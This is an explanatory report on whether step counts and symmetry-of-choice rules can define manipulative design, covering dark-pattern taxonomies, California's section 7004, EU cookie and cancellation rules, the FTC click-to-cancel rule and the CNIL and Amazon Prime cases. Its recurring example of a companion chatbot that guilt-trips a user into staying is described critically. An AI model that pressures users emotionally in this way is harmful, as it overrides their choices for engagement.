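# Can Interface Standards Define and Limit Manipulation by AI? Friction, Symmetry of Choice and the Alternative of Intent

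## What is manipulation, and what would it take to measure it?

Manipulative design means building a website, app or other digital service so that people make choices they would not otherwise make. Consumer and data protection authorities judge it partly by things an inspector can count, such as how many steps it takes to refuse an offer compared with accepting it. Conversational AI (systems people write or talk to, such as chatbots) and AI agents (systems that act for a user, such as by browsing or buying) can also steer people, but it is not obvious that counting works for them.

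A subscription service might let customers sign up with one click but make them go through a long series of menus, offers and confirmation screens to cancel. An inspector can count the steps in each process and compare the totals. A companion chatbot might respond to a user's goodbye by saying it will be lonely and begging for a few more minutes. This adds no steps, and the user can close the app at any moment, so anything wrong with the reply lies in its wording and its effect on the user.

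### Manipulation and its neighbours

Philosophers usually treat manipulation as one of several ways of influencing people. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, distinguishes it from coercion and rational persuasion. Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer (2021), in *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, a review of research on manipulative interfaces, give working definitions. Persuading someone means appealing openly to their capacity for conscious decision, coercing them means forcing or threatening them, and manipulating them means subverting their decision-making so that they are no longer the author of the decision. Deception, which means causing a false belief, is a common tool of manipulation but not a necessary one, since a guilt trip can work without any false statement.

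The borders of manipulation are harder to draw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised in March 2026) gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans but has run out of good reasons to offer her. He might charm her, nag her, exaggerate the advantages, or make her feel guilty. People at least sometimes call each of these manipulation. But guilt may be a fair response if Tonya's plans are seriously immoral, so the tactic alone does not settle whether Irving is manipulating her. Defining manipulation as everything between persuasion and coercion does not help either. Anyone who accepts that definition and also holds that manipulation is always wrong must conclude that rational persuasion is the only legitimate form of influence, which few people would accept.

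Narrower accounts fall roughly into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as a kind of trickery, or as a kind of pressure. Some philosophers combine these, and some doubt that any definition will work. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold an influential version of the bypassing view, in which manipulation is hidden influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition fits subliminal messages and many framing tricks, but it fits nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips badly because the target will almost certainly notice them. One proposed fix is to require only that the influencer's intention stay hidden.

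Neither of the opening cases is hidden in the first sense. A customer who clicks past yet another retention offer knows what is going on, and the chatbot's user can read the plea. A law that equated manipulation with covert influence would probably cover neither. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) counts at least seven EU laws that deal with manipulative design, explicitly or implicitly, and finds that none of them defines manipulation.

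### Choice architecture, friction and sludge

Behavioural economists took a more practical approach by studying choice architecture, the way options are arranged and presented. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein used the word "nudge" for an arrangement that steers people towards one option while leaving them free to choose another. The standard example is a retirement savings plan that enrols employees unless they opt out, which raises participation because most people keep the default.

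Every interface has some choice architecture, so a standard for measuring manipulation has no natural zero point for its scale. The same is true of choices outside software. A surgeon has to describe an operation in terms of survival or of deaths, and patients are more likely to agree when they hear of a 90% survival rate than of a 10% fatality rate. But it doesn't follow that deliberate steering cannot be manipulative, as defenders of nudges argue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a good counterexample. Passengers on a packed subway car will inevitably bump into each other, but this doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out of the door just before it closes.

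Friction is the effort it takes a person to carry out a choice, whether in steps, time or attention. Friction that makes it harder for people to do what they want or what is good for them is called sludge. Friction that helps them, such as a bank asking for confirmation before a large payment, is called protective friction. The two can look identical, which makes them hard to tell apart by measurement. Some laws impose a cooling-off period on purchases so that buyers can reconsider under less pressure. Some social media services also impose one before they will delete an account, and researchers list that delay among manipulative designs. Timing the delays would not distinguish these cases, because they differ in which choice is delayed and who gains from it.

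### From a list of tricks to an ontology

The British designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010 for tricks in websites and apps that "make you do things that you didn't mean to". The term now refers to interface designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make, though many people now prefer "deceptive design". Brignull's published list of named types had settled at twelve by 2018. One of them, the "roach motel", is a situation that is easy to get into and hard to get out of, and the subscription above is a clear example. "Confirmshaming" means making people feel guilty for declining, which is close to what the chatbot does.

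Other lists followed quickly. Gregory Conti and Edward Sobiesk published eleven categories of malicious interface in the same year as Brignull. *Integrating Dark Pattern Taxonomies* (2024) recounts that they drew on what 22 undergraduates collected over a year and on input from about 75 people at a hackers' conference. Later researchers made lists for video games and for privacy. In 2018 Colin Gray and coauthors sorted examples posted on Twitter into five broad strategies: nagging, obstruction, sneaking, interface interference and forced action. Regulators then wrote their own lists, often with new names for patterns that researchers had already described.

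The definitions were as inconsistent as the lists. Mathur and coauthors compared nineteen of them from research papers, official reports and legislation. Eight included the designer's intent, and another eight did not address the designer's role. Ten mentioned neither benefit to the company nor harm to the user. Several authors had listed patterns that their own definitions excluded. Brignull, for example, defined dark patterns as tricks but listed confirmshaming, which Mathur and coauthors call "entirely (and frustratingly) transparent to users". They concluded that dark patterns have a family resemblance but no feature common to all of them.

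*An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024) merges ten taxonomies, five academic and five regulatory, into one with three levels. Gray, Santos and colleagues started with 245 entries, traced where each came from, and grouped the duplicates. A high-level pattern is a general strategy, such as obstruction. A meso-level pattern is an angle of attack, such as adding steps. A low-level pattern is a specific way to carry this out on a screen, such as the "privacy maze", in which a user must go through page after page to find a setting. The ontology has 5 high-level, 25 meso-level and 35 low-level patterns, 65 in all (the paper's abstract gives 64).

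Only the low level matters directly for measurement, because Gray and colleagues expect inspection or software to be able to detect patterns there. They tie that level to things with a visual form or a sequence in time. An inspector can easily check for a roach motel by trying to find the cancel button. The chatbot's plea could plausibly be classed as nagging, shaming or emotional manipulation, but none of those categories specifies what an inspector should look for in free text.

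The catalogue also keeps growing. *A Comprehensive Study on Dark Patterns* (2024) drew on 113 publications to identify 68 types, 24 of them additions to Gray's taxonomy. Caragay, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Dark Patterns* that because a list of forbidden designs is never complete, a company that avoids every known pattern still cannot be sure it is legally safe.

### Six attributes, and which of them can be counted

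Another approach is to identify the properties that the listed designs share, rather than extend the lists. Mathur and other coauthors proposed five such properties in a 2019 study of shopping websites, and the 2021 review added a sixth, disparate treatment.

A design is *asymmetric* if it puts unequal burdens on the available choices. The review's example is a cookie banner on HuffPost, where clicking "OK" accepted tracking at once but refusing it meant going through seven screens. A *restrictive* design removes choices that should be available. For example, the lingerie retailer Savage X Fenty let customers join online but cancel only by telephone. *Disparate treatment* puts one group of users at a disadvantage, as in games where players with money can pay to skip challenges that others must work through. A *covert* design hides how it influences people. For example, a shop can add a decoy,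 an option that hardly anyone is supposed to buy, to make another option look better. A *deceptive* design causes false beliefs. The classic example is the fake countdown timer, and more than 40% of the timers in the 2019 study either restarted when they ran out or had no bearing on the offer. *Information hiding* delays or obscures something the user needs to know, such as the fact that a purchase is a recurring subscription.

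An inspector would have to check these attributes in very different ways. The division below is rough, and most attributes belong partly in more than one column.

| Attribute | What an inspector could count or observe | What someone would have to judge | What would need data on users or company records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | Steps, screens and seconds for each option | Whether guilt or confusing wording burdens one option | How many people give up on the harder route |
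| Restrictive | Whether an option exists, such as a reject button or online cancellation | Which options ought to exist | How many people wanted the missing option |
| Disparate treatment | Differences between the versions that test accounts receive | Whether a difference is unfair | Which groups really get which version |
| Covert | Very little | Whether an ordinary person would see the influence | Whether users did see it |
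| Deceptive | Whether a timer restarts | Whether a true statement misleads | What users came to believe; whether stock was really low |
| Information hiding | The screen on which the full price first appears | Whether the information was necessary | Whether buyers knew that they were subscribing |

Asymmetry and restriction are the easiest to count, which is why rules about symmetry of choice (the requirement that one option be no longer, harder or slower to take than its alternative) developed around them. But counting captures only part of asymmetry. Mathur and coauthors treat confirmshaming as asymmetric because it attaches guilt to one choice and not the other. By that reasoning, the chatbot's plea is also asymmetric, since it makes leaving unpleasant and staying easy. The step count (the number of actions between a fixed starting point and a completed choice) is the same for leaving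 and staying, so identifying this asymmetry depends entirely on judgement.

### Design, effect and intent

Laws against manipulation can ask about the interface, about what it does to people, or about what somebody meant by it.

A design test judges a feature of the interface itself, whatever its purpose or result. For example, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, describes a pattern in which a protective setting takes more steps to reach than an invasive one. The evidence can be screenshots, a video of the route through the interface, or an expert's written account of each step. In *Leveraging interdisciplinary methods for evidence collection in enforcement*, Gunawan, Gray and colleagues (2025) examined seven prominent cases in the EU and the United States and inferred that the authorities had relied on this kind of expert inspection in all of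 them.

An effect test checks whether a practice distorts people's choices. This requires evidence about people, usually from a comparison in which researchers show the suspect design to one randomly chosen group and a neutral version to another, and see how the choices differ. Someone then has to decide how much difference is too much. The legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz proposed that a design fails if it more than doubles the rate at which people accept an offer. Above that threshold, any given acceptance is more likely than not to have been caused by the design. To see why, suppose a share *a* of people accept on the neutral screen and a share *b* accept on the suspect one. At most *a* would have accepted either way, so at least *b* − *a* accepted only because of the design. That is (*b* − *a*)/*b* of all acceptances, which exceeds one half whenever *b* is more than twice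 *a*. If acceptance rises from 10% to 25%, for example, the design caused at least 15 of every 25 acceptances.

However, the rule cannot detect manipulation when more than half of people accept on the neutral screen, because no design can double that rate. If 60% accept, a screen so coercive that everybody accepted would pass the test, although it had changed the decision of 40 people in every hundred. Another possible threshold, used in the US Federal Trade Commission's guidelines on endorsements, is whether an undisclosed advertisement misleads "a significant minority of consumers". This threshold needs no comparison design, but somebody has to decide what counts as significant.

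Where measuring manipulation requires a comparison with a neutral design, the choice of that design can decide the result. Mathur and coauthors suggest basing it on regulation, users' expectations, the same design without the suspect feature, or competitors' designs. Caragay and colleagues argue that presenting every option identically would not work as a standard, since designers have good reason to emphasise the options that most people want. They instead call a design dark if it departs from what users have learned to expect of that kind of feature and benefits the company at the user's expense. On this view, a push to buy an overpriced extended warranty is tolerable because shoppers expect it. This seems too generous, because if every subscription service made leaving difficult, customers would come to expect that too, and the practice would no longer count as dark.

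An intent test depends on whether someone, or some system, aimed to manipulate. With a company, the best proof is internal documents such as emails, training manuals and instructions to designers. Gunawan and colleagues note that enforcers can demand these and outside researchers generally cannot. In its complaint against Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, the Federal Trade Commission quoted a designer on "adding friction for friction's sake". Such evidence is powerful, but it may not exist if a company ran automated experiments on thousands of variants and kept whichever sold most. With an AI system, it is also unclear whose intention is in question, or whether the system has any.

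Actual laws mix the three. Slides on the website of the Dutch Authority for Consumers and Markets set two definitions side by side. California's privacy rules are based on an interface's effect on autonomy, "regardless of a business's intent". The EU's Digital Services Act covers practices that distort choice "either purposefully or in effect", so proof of either is enough. The EU's AI Act reintroduces purpose by referring to "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that impair people's decisions.

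### What makes a measure usable in law

A measure of manipulation that interests researchers can still be useless to a regulator. To serve as a legal standard, it has to be valid, repeatable, easy to check and hard to game, and meeting one of these requirements can make the others harder to meet.

A measure is valid if it tracks what the law is meant to address. A step count is valid to the extent that extra steps correlate with manipulation. It can wrongly flag a helpful confirmation screen or pass a one-click exit that displays a cruel message. Effect tests come closer to measuring what the law is meant to address, but they are subject to every dispute about baselines and thresholds.

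Repeatability means two competent inspectors reach the same result and can show how. Rossi and Parkin (2026), in *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*, interviewed nine practitioners who work in or alongside regulators in the EU, and repeatability was one of their strongest demands. Companies will challenge the evidence, so it must be traceable from the first screenshot onward. Even the choice of browser can matter when someone scans cookie banners. One interviewee at a data protection agency called identifying dark patterns "quite subjective" and said the agency does not risk acting without strong evidence. Repeatability is harder to achieve with chatbots, because the same goodbye may get a different answer every time an inspector types it.

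The effort needed to measure manipulation matters because there are many services and few officials. An official at a consumer agency told Rossi and Parkin that regulators "cannot fine 30,000 businesses even in 100 years". *50 Shades of Deceptive Patterns* (Sun, 2025) presents a detection tool based on commercial AI models that can interpret images. In a study of 2,000 popular apps and websites, 25.7% of the apps and 49.0% of the websites contained at least one deceptive pattern. But detecting a pattern does not establish a violation. Rossi and Parkin's interviewees all wanted a person to make the legal decision, and they needed the finding to match a specific legal provision. The same official also worried that agencies might end up pursuing whichever practices are easiest to build tools for. That could draw enforcement away from the practices that do the most harm.

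Companies can also game a standard. According to Rossi and Parkin, some block internet traffic from government addresses or write their code so that automated scanners have trouble reading it, and an interviewee at a non-governmental organisation suspected that a company might restore the old design a year after removing it. These tactics rely on concealment, but a firm can also game a published threshold openly. If cancelling must take as few steps as joining, the firm can comply by removing the extra screens, then put a single sentence on the last one telling customers how much they will be missed.

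## How do click-count and symmetry-of-choice rules work?

California's privacy regulations come closer than most laws to counting steps. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives residents rights over their personal information, including the right to stop a business from selling it or sharing it for targeted advertising. Section 7004 of the act's regulations governs how businesses take requests to exercise these rights and how they ask for consent. It does not cover ordinary purchases or subscriptions.

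### Section 7004

Under the regulation that the California Privacy Protection Agency (2026) now enforces, the path to a more privacy-protective option must not be "longer or more difficult or time-consuming" than the path to a less protective one. This requirement, called "symmetry in choice", applies in only one direction, because a business may make refusing quicker than accepting. Length, difficulty and time are separate tests, so a refusal that takes no more clicks than acceptance can still break the rule if every page takes ten seconds to load. Steps and seconds are easy to measure, but the regulation gives no unit for difficulty.

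Of the five official examples of asymmetry, only two depend on the number of steps. In the first, opting out of the sale of personal information should take no more steps than opting in. The opt-out count starts when the consumer clicks the "Do Not Sell or Share My Personal Information" link and ends when the request is complete. The second is a website banner with the buttons "Accept All" and "More Information" (or "Preferences"), which fails because accepting takes one step and refusing takes more. A banner with "Accept All" and "Decline All" would pass.

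An inspector can judge the remaining examples without counting. A choice between "Yes" and "Ask me later" fails because there is no way to say no. A "yes" button that is larger or more eye-catching than the "no" button also fails. A form for a financial incentive programme fails if it enrols people by default or makes joining more prominent than declining.

Section 7004 also bars businesses from using double negatives or misleading statements, making people click through disruptive screens before they can opt out, or adding "unnecessary burden or friction". Businesses must also test that their request methods work. A separate section requires the opt-out link to look like the links near it, which matters because the official count begins only once the consumer has found and clicked the link.

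Under California's privacy regulation, agreement that a business obtains through a dark pattern does not count as consent. An interface is a dark pattern if it substantially impairs people's choices. The designer's intent is not decisive but remains "a factor to be considered". *Avoiding Dark Patterns* (2024), an advisory from the California Privacy Protection Agency's enforcement staff, slightly simplifies this test when it says "Dark patterns are about effect, not intent." A business that learns of the effect and leaves the design in place cannot use innocent intentions as a defense.

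Section 7004 applies a design test before an effect test. An inspector with a recording of an "Accept All" and "Preferences" banner can cite the official example and does not have to prove that anyone accepted against their wishes. If a design matches no example, the argument is more likely to depend on its effect.

### What changed in 2026

The California Privacy Protection Agency's board adopted the current text in July 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments*. Prighter, a compliance firm, reproduces the older version in *Requirements for Methods for Submitting CCPA Requests and Obtaining Consumer Consent*. Comparing the two versions shows how much a few words about where to start counting can matter.

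The old text counted opt-out steps from the click on the "Do Not Sell" link, as the current text does. It counted opt-in steps from "the first indication by the consumer to the business of their interest", and only for people opting back in after having opted out. That first indication is hard to pin down. It might be a click on a help page several screens before the actual request, and the earlier the opt-in count begins, the more steps a business can put into its opt-out.

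The new text drops that definition and no longer limits the comparison to people who had opted out before. It compares opting out with opting in "where the business offers a link" to learn more about opting in. This most naturally means that both counts now run from a link to a completed request, which would be fairer and easier to check. But the regulation no longer states where the opt-in count begins, so a business could still dispute the starting point.

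Most of the other changes made the rule stricter. "Should" became "must" in several places. The agency added examples about button prominence and financial incentives, and one about a countdown clock for a discount that does not expire. Closing a consent pop-up no longer counts as agreeing to it, a change that Greenberg Traurig's *Revised and New CCPA Regulations Set to Take Effect* (2025) highlighted for businesses that had been inferring consent that way. The agency also called the examples a "non-exhaustive list of dark patterns" instead of just illustrative, as in the old text.

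### Counting one banner

The 2024 advisory included three sample banners for businesses to assess. One had two buttons, "Enhance my experience" and "Other choices". Another had a settings panel with cookie categories, an "Agree" button and a "Save settings" button.

Suppose a website's cookie banner has two buttons, "Enhance my experience" and "Other choices", and the second opens a panel with switches for performance, functional and targeting cookies, all turned on. A visitor can accept everything by clicking "Enhance my experience". To refuse everything optional, a visitor has to click "Other choices", turn off three switches and click "Save settings". Accepting therefore takes one step and refusing takes five, although other ways of counting are defensible.

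| Where the count starts | What counts as a step | Steps to accept | Steps to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The banner appears | Each click | 1 | 5 |
| The banner appears | Each screen on which the visitor has to act | 1 | 2 |
| The settings panel is open | Each click | 1 | 4 |
| The settings panel is open | Each screen on which the visitor has to act | 1 | 1 |
| The page loads with all cookies already running | Each click | 0 | 5 |

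A count can realistically start at the panel, because a link at the foot of the page may lead straight to it. Someone who arrives that way can accept or refuse on the same screen, so the two choices are equal when measured in screens, even though refusing takes four clicks and accepting takes one, on "Agree". Small changes to the panel can also change the number of clicks. If the three switches were off by default, refusing from the banner would take two clicks instead of five.

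The size of the gap varies a great deal, but refusing takes longer in four of the five rows. A rule that only compares the two paths can therefore work despite some disagreement about what a step is, as long as inspectors use the same definition for both. California's official example settles this case anyway, because it starts the comparison at the banner.

The last row of the table is a harder problem. Californian law generally lets businesses sell personal information until the consumer objects, so a website may set its cookies before the visitor does anything. In a column for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan argued that symmetry cannot exist in such a system until the consumer decides to act, because the default "will always be frictionless in comparison". Accepting the default takes no steps, so no redesign can make refusing it take fewer. He also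 reported that most privacy professionals who discussed the advisory online thought none of its three samples was fully clear and symmetrical.

It can be just as hard to tell where the count ends, because refusing cookies is not necessarily the same as opting out of the sale of data. The pre-2026 rules, which Prighter's *Requests to Opt-out of Sale/Sharing* reproduces, did not accept a cookie banner by itself as an opt-out method, on the grounds that cookies concern the collection of information and not its sale. A visitor who clicked "Save settings" might reasonably have believed they had opted out of the sale when, legally, they had not started to.

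### Friction that begins after the last click

An inspector who checks only the steps up to the "Submit" button will miss many obstacles that come later. *Comments of Consumer Reports* (Schwartz and Brookman, 2026) describes what happened when the consumer organisation helped people use their rights under Californian law. In an audit of 120 businesses, 30% made consumers verify themselves before opting out, for example by answering an email, although the regulations forbid this for opt-outs. Some businesses invited requests by email and then replied with a link to a web form, even when the email had contained everything they needed. One news service made people who wanted their data deleted fill out an additional declaration under penalty of perjury.

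Some companies accept only one request at a time. Since a business may take up to 90 days to handle each one, two requests could take six months without requiring an unusual number of clicks.

In principle the Californian count covers much of this, because it runs to "completion of the request". But to check compliance, an inspector has to submit real requests and wait for the answers, which is much slower than looking at a screen. Schwartz and Brookman accept that deletion and access requests need some verification, since a stalker or identity thief could send a false one. They object to checks out of proportion to that risk, such as the several rounds of two-factor authentication that an office supply store required to delete contact details and purchase history.

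At a board meeting in November 2026, agency staff members Anderson and McCulloh (2026), in *Reducing Friction in the Exercise of Privacy Rights*, recommended explicit bans on unnecessary steps, such as making people solve several CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell humans from software), and on hiding privacy pages from search engines. They suggested judging whether a step is unnecessary partly by how the business treats its customers in other contexts. A shop that takes a large order without a CAPTCHA would then struggle to justify requiring three for an opt-out. They also recommended adding an example to section 7004 that compares the steps for giving consent with the steps for withdrawing it.

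These are recommendations, not yet rules. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2026) lists the sections that the board considered amending through formal rulemaking at the same meeting, and section 7004 is not among them. Industry groups have resisted new requirements. According to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Prefer California Opt-Out Guidance Instead of Rules*, the Association of National Advertisers warned that rules about how businesses word and frame choices could conflict with protections for commercial speech. That objection would be stronger against a rule about what a chatbot may write than against one about how many buttons a form has.

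California is also trying to avoid the counting problem with opt-out preference signals. A person turns on one setting, and their browser tells every website they visit not to sell or share their data. From January 2027, state law will require browsers to offer such a setting. On 4 December 2026 CalPrivacy (2026), as the agency now calls itself, opened a formal comment period on new rules for the signals. The signals should reduce the work of opting out from a few clicks per website to a few clicks in total, but websites can add some clicks back. Schwartz and Brookman found businesses responding to the signal with pop-ups, and they expect these to bring back the fatigue that the signal was meant to reduce.

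### Cookies and cancellation buttons in Europe

European law starts from the opposite default. A website needs consent before it sets nonessential cookies, so a visitor who does nothing has refused. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, also requires withdrawing consent to be as easy as giving it. Regulators such as France's data protection authority have concluded that refusing cookies must be as easy as accepting them.

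This is the same idea as California's symmetry rule, but without a prescribed method of counting. Ease covers more than the length of the path, so an authority can object to a pale grey "reject" link beside a bright "accept" button even though each takes one click. That breadth also leaves more room for argument about borderline designs. The favourable default helps less when the banner covers the page, because the visitor has to respond to the banner to read the page.

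For cancellation, Germany instead specified the route itself. Since July 2022, companies that sell ongoing contracts to consumers online have had to provide a button labelled "cancel contracts here" or something equally clear. It leads to a page where the customer identifies themselves and the contract, and a second button, "cancel now", sends the notice. An inspector only needs to check that the buttons exist, have suitable labels and lead where they should, and does not need to know how the customer signed up.

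The EU has since copied the two-button design for withdrawal, which means undoing a recent purchase, usually within 14 days and without giving a reason. Cancellation, by contrast, ends a contract that might have run for years. Under Directive 2023/2673, traders who conclude contracts through a website or app have had to offer a withdrawal function since June 2026. The customer clicks "withdraw from contract here", gives their details, and confirms.

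ECC-Net (2026), the network of European Consumer Centres that helps people with cross-border complaints, wants something similar for ending any online subscription, with a limit of "no more than two to three clicks". It describes customers facing repeated confirmation screens, emotionally loaded messages and misleading buttons. A click limit would deal well with the repeated screens but would not address the emotional messages. ECC-Net's paper also does not define where the clicks begin, and a three-click limit is much more demanding if counted from the home page than from a page deep in the account settings.

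### Click to cancel in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to set a comparative rule for the whole United States. *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) gives the background. A "negative option" is any sale in which the seller treats a customer's silence as permission to charge, typically a free trial that turns into a paid subscription. The FTC has regulated some of these sales since 1973, but the original rule covers only prenotification plans, in which a seller such as a book club announces the next shipment and sends it unless the customer declines in time. A 2010 law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, covers online subscriptions more generally and requires a "simple" way to stop the charges, but it sets no standard for how simple that must be.

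The FTC announced its "click to cancel" rule in October 2024 to fill this gap. The rule required cancelling to be at least as easy as signing up, for every kind of negative option and in every medium. By then the FTC was receiving nearly 70 complaints a day about such subscriptions, up from 42 a day in 2021.

The rule never took effect. On 8 July 2025, six days before businesses had to comply, the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck it down in *Custom Communications v. FTC*. As Dickinson Wright's *Rule Interrupted* explains, the FTC must publish a preliminary analysis of costs, benefits and alternatives when a rule will have an annual economic effect of more than $100 million. The agency skipped this step even after learning that the costs would exceed the threshold. The court's reasons were entirely procedural, so the decision is not evidence that a comparative standard is unworkable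 or unlawful. The 1973 rule and the 2010 law were left in place.

In March 2026 the FTC restarted its rulemaking with an advance notice, the stage before a formal proposal, which contains no draft text. Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026) points out that the notice asks whether a new rule is necessary at all. The summary in the FTC's *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* describes the aim as letting people cancel "without unwarranted obstacles". A rule with that wording would require judging whether an obstacle is justified instead of comparing cancelling with signing up, which would be more flexible but much harder to check. Meanwhile, New York City passed its own click-to-cancel rules in July 2026, according to Bode's *NYC Passes Click To Cancel Rules As Lina Khan Lives On* (2026).

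### "No harder than" and "at most"

A relative rule compares the number of steps in two paths, while an absolute rule limits the number in one. If joining a service takes *j* steps and cancelling takes *c*, the relative rule is *c* ≤ *j*. ECC-Net's proposal, read generously, is the absolute rule *c* ≤ 3.

The two rules can give different results for the same company. Suppose a meal delivery service needs an address, a delivery time, dietary preferences and a card number, so joining takes ten steps. The relative rule allows ten steps for cancelling, although the company already has all this information and two would probably be enough. The absolute limit of three steps would prohibit this. A news app that sells subscriptions with a single tap and needs three to cancel meets the absolute limit but breaks the relative rule.

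| Service | Steps to join | Steps to cancel | Cancelling no longer than joining? | Cancelling in at most three steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meal delivery | 10 | 8 | Yes | No |
| News app | 1 | 3 | No | Yes |
| News app with a guilt-inducing message beside the cancel button | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

A legislator could require both, so that cancelling took no more than three steps or the number needed to join, whichever was lower. The first two services would violate this rule, but the third would still comply.

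The relative rule has a considerable advantage over an absolute limit because it gives companies a reason to avoid friction. A business that wants a six-step exit has to build a six-step entrance, and will lose customers there. An absolute limit creates no such pressure, and companies are likely to use all the steps it permits. Somebody also has to choose the number. Three clicks may be plenty for ending a newspaper subscription but too few for deleting an account full of medical records, where a further identity check protects the customer.

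A relative rule, however, needs a suitable comparison, and the obvious one is not always right. A subscriber who is thinking of leaving is choosing between cancelling and staying, and staying takes no steps because the subscription renews automatically. Compared with staying, every cancellation process is asymmetrical, for the reason Zweifel-Keegan gave about cookies. The click-to-cancel rule avoided this result by comparing cancellation with the original sign-up, which might have happened years earlier. That is a sensible choice, but it is a policy decision about what counts as fair, which an inspector could not discover by measuring.

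Both kinds of rule also reward companies for packing more into each step. A company can merge five short screens into one long screen with five questions, which lowers the count without saving the customer any effort. California's additional limits on difficulty and time partly address this. Its ban on "unnecessary" friction goes further, since a pointless question violates it regardless of the number of steps. But inspectors who agree on the number of steps may well disagree about which were necessary.

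### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* on 11 November 2026. The proposal relies mainly on a broad ban and a list of forbidden designs. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's general law against misleading and aggressive selling, with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would also add rules on dark patterns, addictive design and fairness in contracts, among other subjects.

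Article 10 is the main provision on interfaces. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that it would prohibit traders from designing, organising or operating an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or that is otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording resembles the ban in the Digital Services Act, but that law covers only online platforms and excludes practices that consumer and privacy law already governs. Article 10 would apply to any trader with an online interface.

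Under this forward-looking effect test, an authority would have to show that a design was likely to manipulate people, but not that it had done so or that anyone meant it to. The general ban sets no step count, so a company could not defend a manipulative exit just by showing that it was short. The word "operating" may be important for AI, because a shop's chatbot composes its messages while the service is running, long after the screen was designed. An authority could plausibly argue that those messages are part of how the trader operates its interface.

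The second part of Article 10 refers to a blacklist of deceptive designs in an annex to the act. These would be unfair in all circumstances, so an authority that found one would not have to show any likely effect on consumers. California also combines a general definition with official examples, but its examples illustrate broader principles, while each blacklisted design would be a separate prohibition.

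Because fixed lists go out of date, the proposal lets the Commission add patterns to the blacklist or modify existing ones through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that does not go through the full lawmaking process. Until now, only the EU's legislature could change the blacklist in the directive. According to the blog's analysis, this power is likely to cause a dispute, because EU law reserves the "essential elements" of legislation for Parliament and the Council, and a new outright prohibition might be one of them.

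Both institutions still have to take a position on the proposal. If they adopt it as drafted, businesses would have 12 months from its entry into force to redesign their interfaces.

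## What role have step counts played in enforcement cases?

Regulators have used step counts in two ways. An unequal count can itself violate a law that requires that refusing be as easy as accepting. If the law only requires cancelling to be "simple", a high count is evidence, and a judge or jury still has to decide what it proves.

### Refusing cookies

In January 2022 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook. Visitors to google.fr, youtube.com and facebook.com could accept all cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them. The CNIL reasoned that people who open a website want to get to it quickly, so making refusal slower pushes them towards accepting, and their consent is therefore not free. It gave the companies three months to make refusing as simple as accepting, after which they would have to pay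 €100,000 for each day of delay.

In both decisions, the violation was the unequal paths for accepting and refusing cookies, and the CNIL did not have to show that anyone at Google or Facebook meant to mislead visitors. Facebook's banner also labelled the button that completed a refusal "Accept Cookies", a problem that a step count would miss because it counts that button as one click like any other.

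The California Privacy Protection Agency applied its symmetry rule to a much smaller gap in March 2025, when it fined American Honda Motor $632,500. To turn off advertising cookies on Honda's website, a visitor had to flip a switch and then confirm. Turning them back on took one click on "Allow All". The agency treated the extra step as a violation because its regulation compares the two paths directly. Honda settled, so no court tested the agency's reading of the rule.

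The fine is a poor guide to how much an extra click costs a company, though. The agency also accused Honda of demanding too much personal information from people who wanted to opt out, making it hard for them to use an agent, and sharing data with advertising companies without the required contracts. It attributed $382,500 of the fine to Honda's handling of requests from 153 consumers. The remaining $250,000 covered everything else, including the cookie tool.

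### Amazon's Iliad

The Federal Trade Commission's case over Amazon Prime, a subscription for faster delivery and video streaming, involved a bigger gap between the steps to join and the steps to cancel, but a looser legal standard. The agency relied on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which requires a "simple" way to cancel but doesn't define the word. According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023), customers could join Prime with one or two clicks but had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options to cancel. Amazon called the cancellation process Iliad, launched it in 2016 and kept it largely unchanged in the United States until 2023.

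The six clicks started from Amazon's home page. A customer opened the Prime membership page, clicked "Manage Membership" and then clicked "End Membership", which led to three more pages instead of ending the membership. The first reminded the customer of the services they had used, the second offered other payment plans, and the third had five buttons, of which only the last, "End Now", cancelled immediately. To reach and complete that step, the customer had to click "Continue to Cancel" twice and then "End Now". Each page also had buttons for keeping the membership or getting a reminder later, and clicking one of these ended the cancellation process and left the subscription running.

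The FTC counted the steps to join from the offer that Amazon showed shoppers at checkout, but counted the steps to cancel from the home page. If the cancellation count had begun after the click on "End Membership", it would have been three clicks instead of six. The end point is debatable too, because the button above "End Now" switched off renewal from the end of the billing period, and many customers would call that cancelling. Cancelling would still have taken more steps than joining on any of these counts, but under a strict numerical rule Amazon could have disputed where to start and stop counting.

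Amazon first asked the US District Court for the Western District of Washington to dismiss the case. Judge John Chun refused in the *Order Denying Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2024), where he had to read the complaint in the light most favourable to the FTC. He described the four screens and six clicks needed to cancel as "significantly more complicated" than signing up. The statute contains no symmetry rule, and Chun took this comparison partly from an earlier case in which a court had ordered a company to make cancelling at least as simple as signing up. He also relied on features the FTC had not counted as steps, including the repeated offers to pause the membership and the need to scroll past other options to find the final button.

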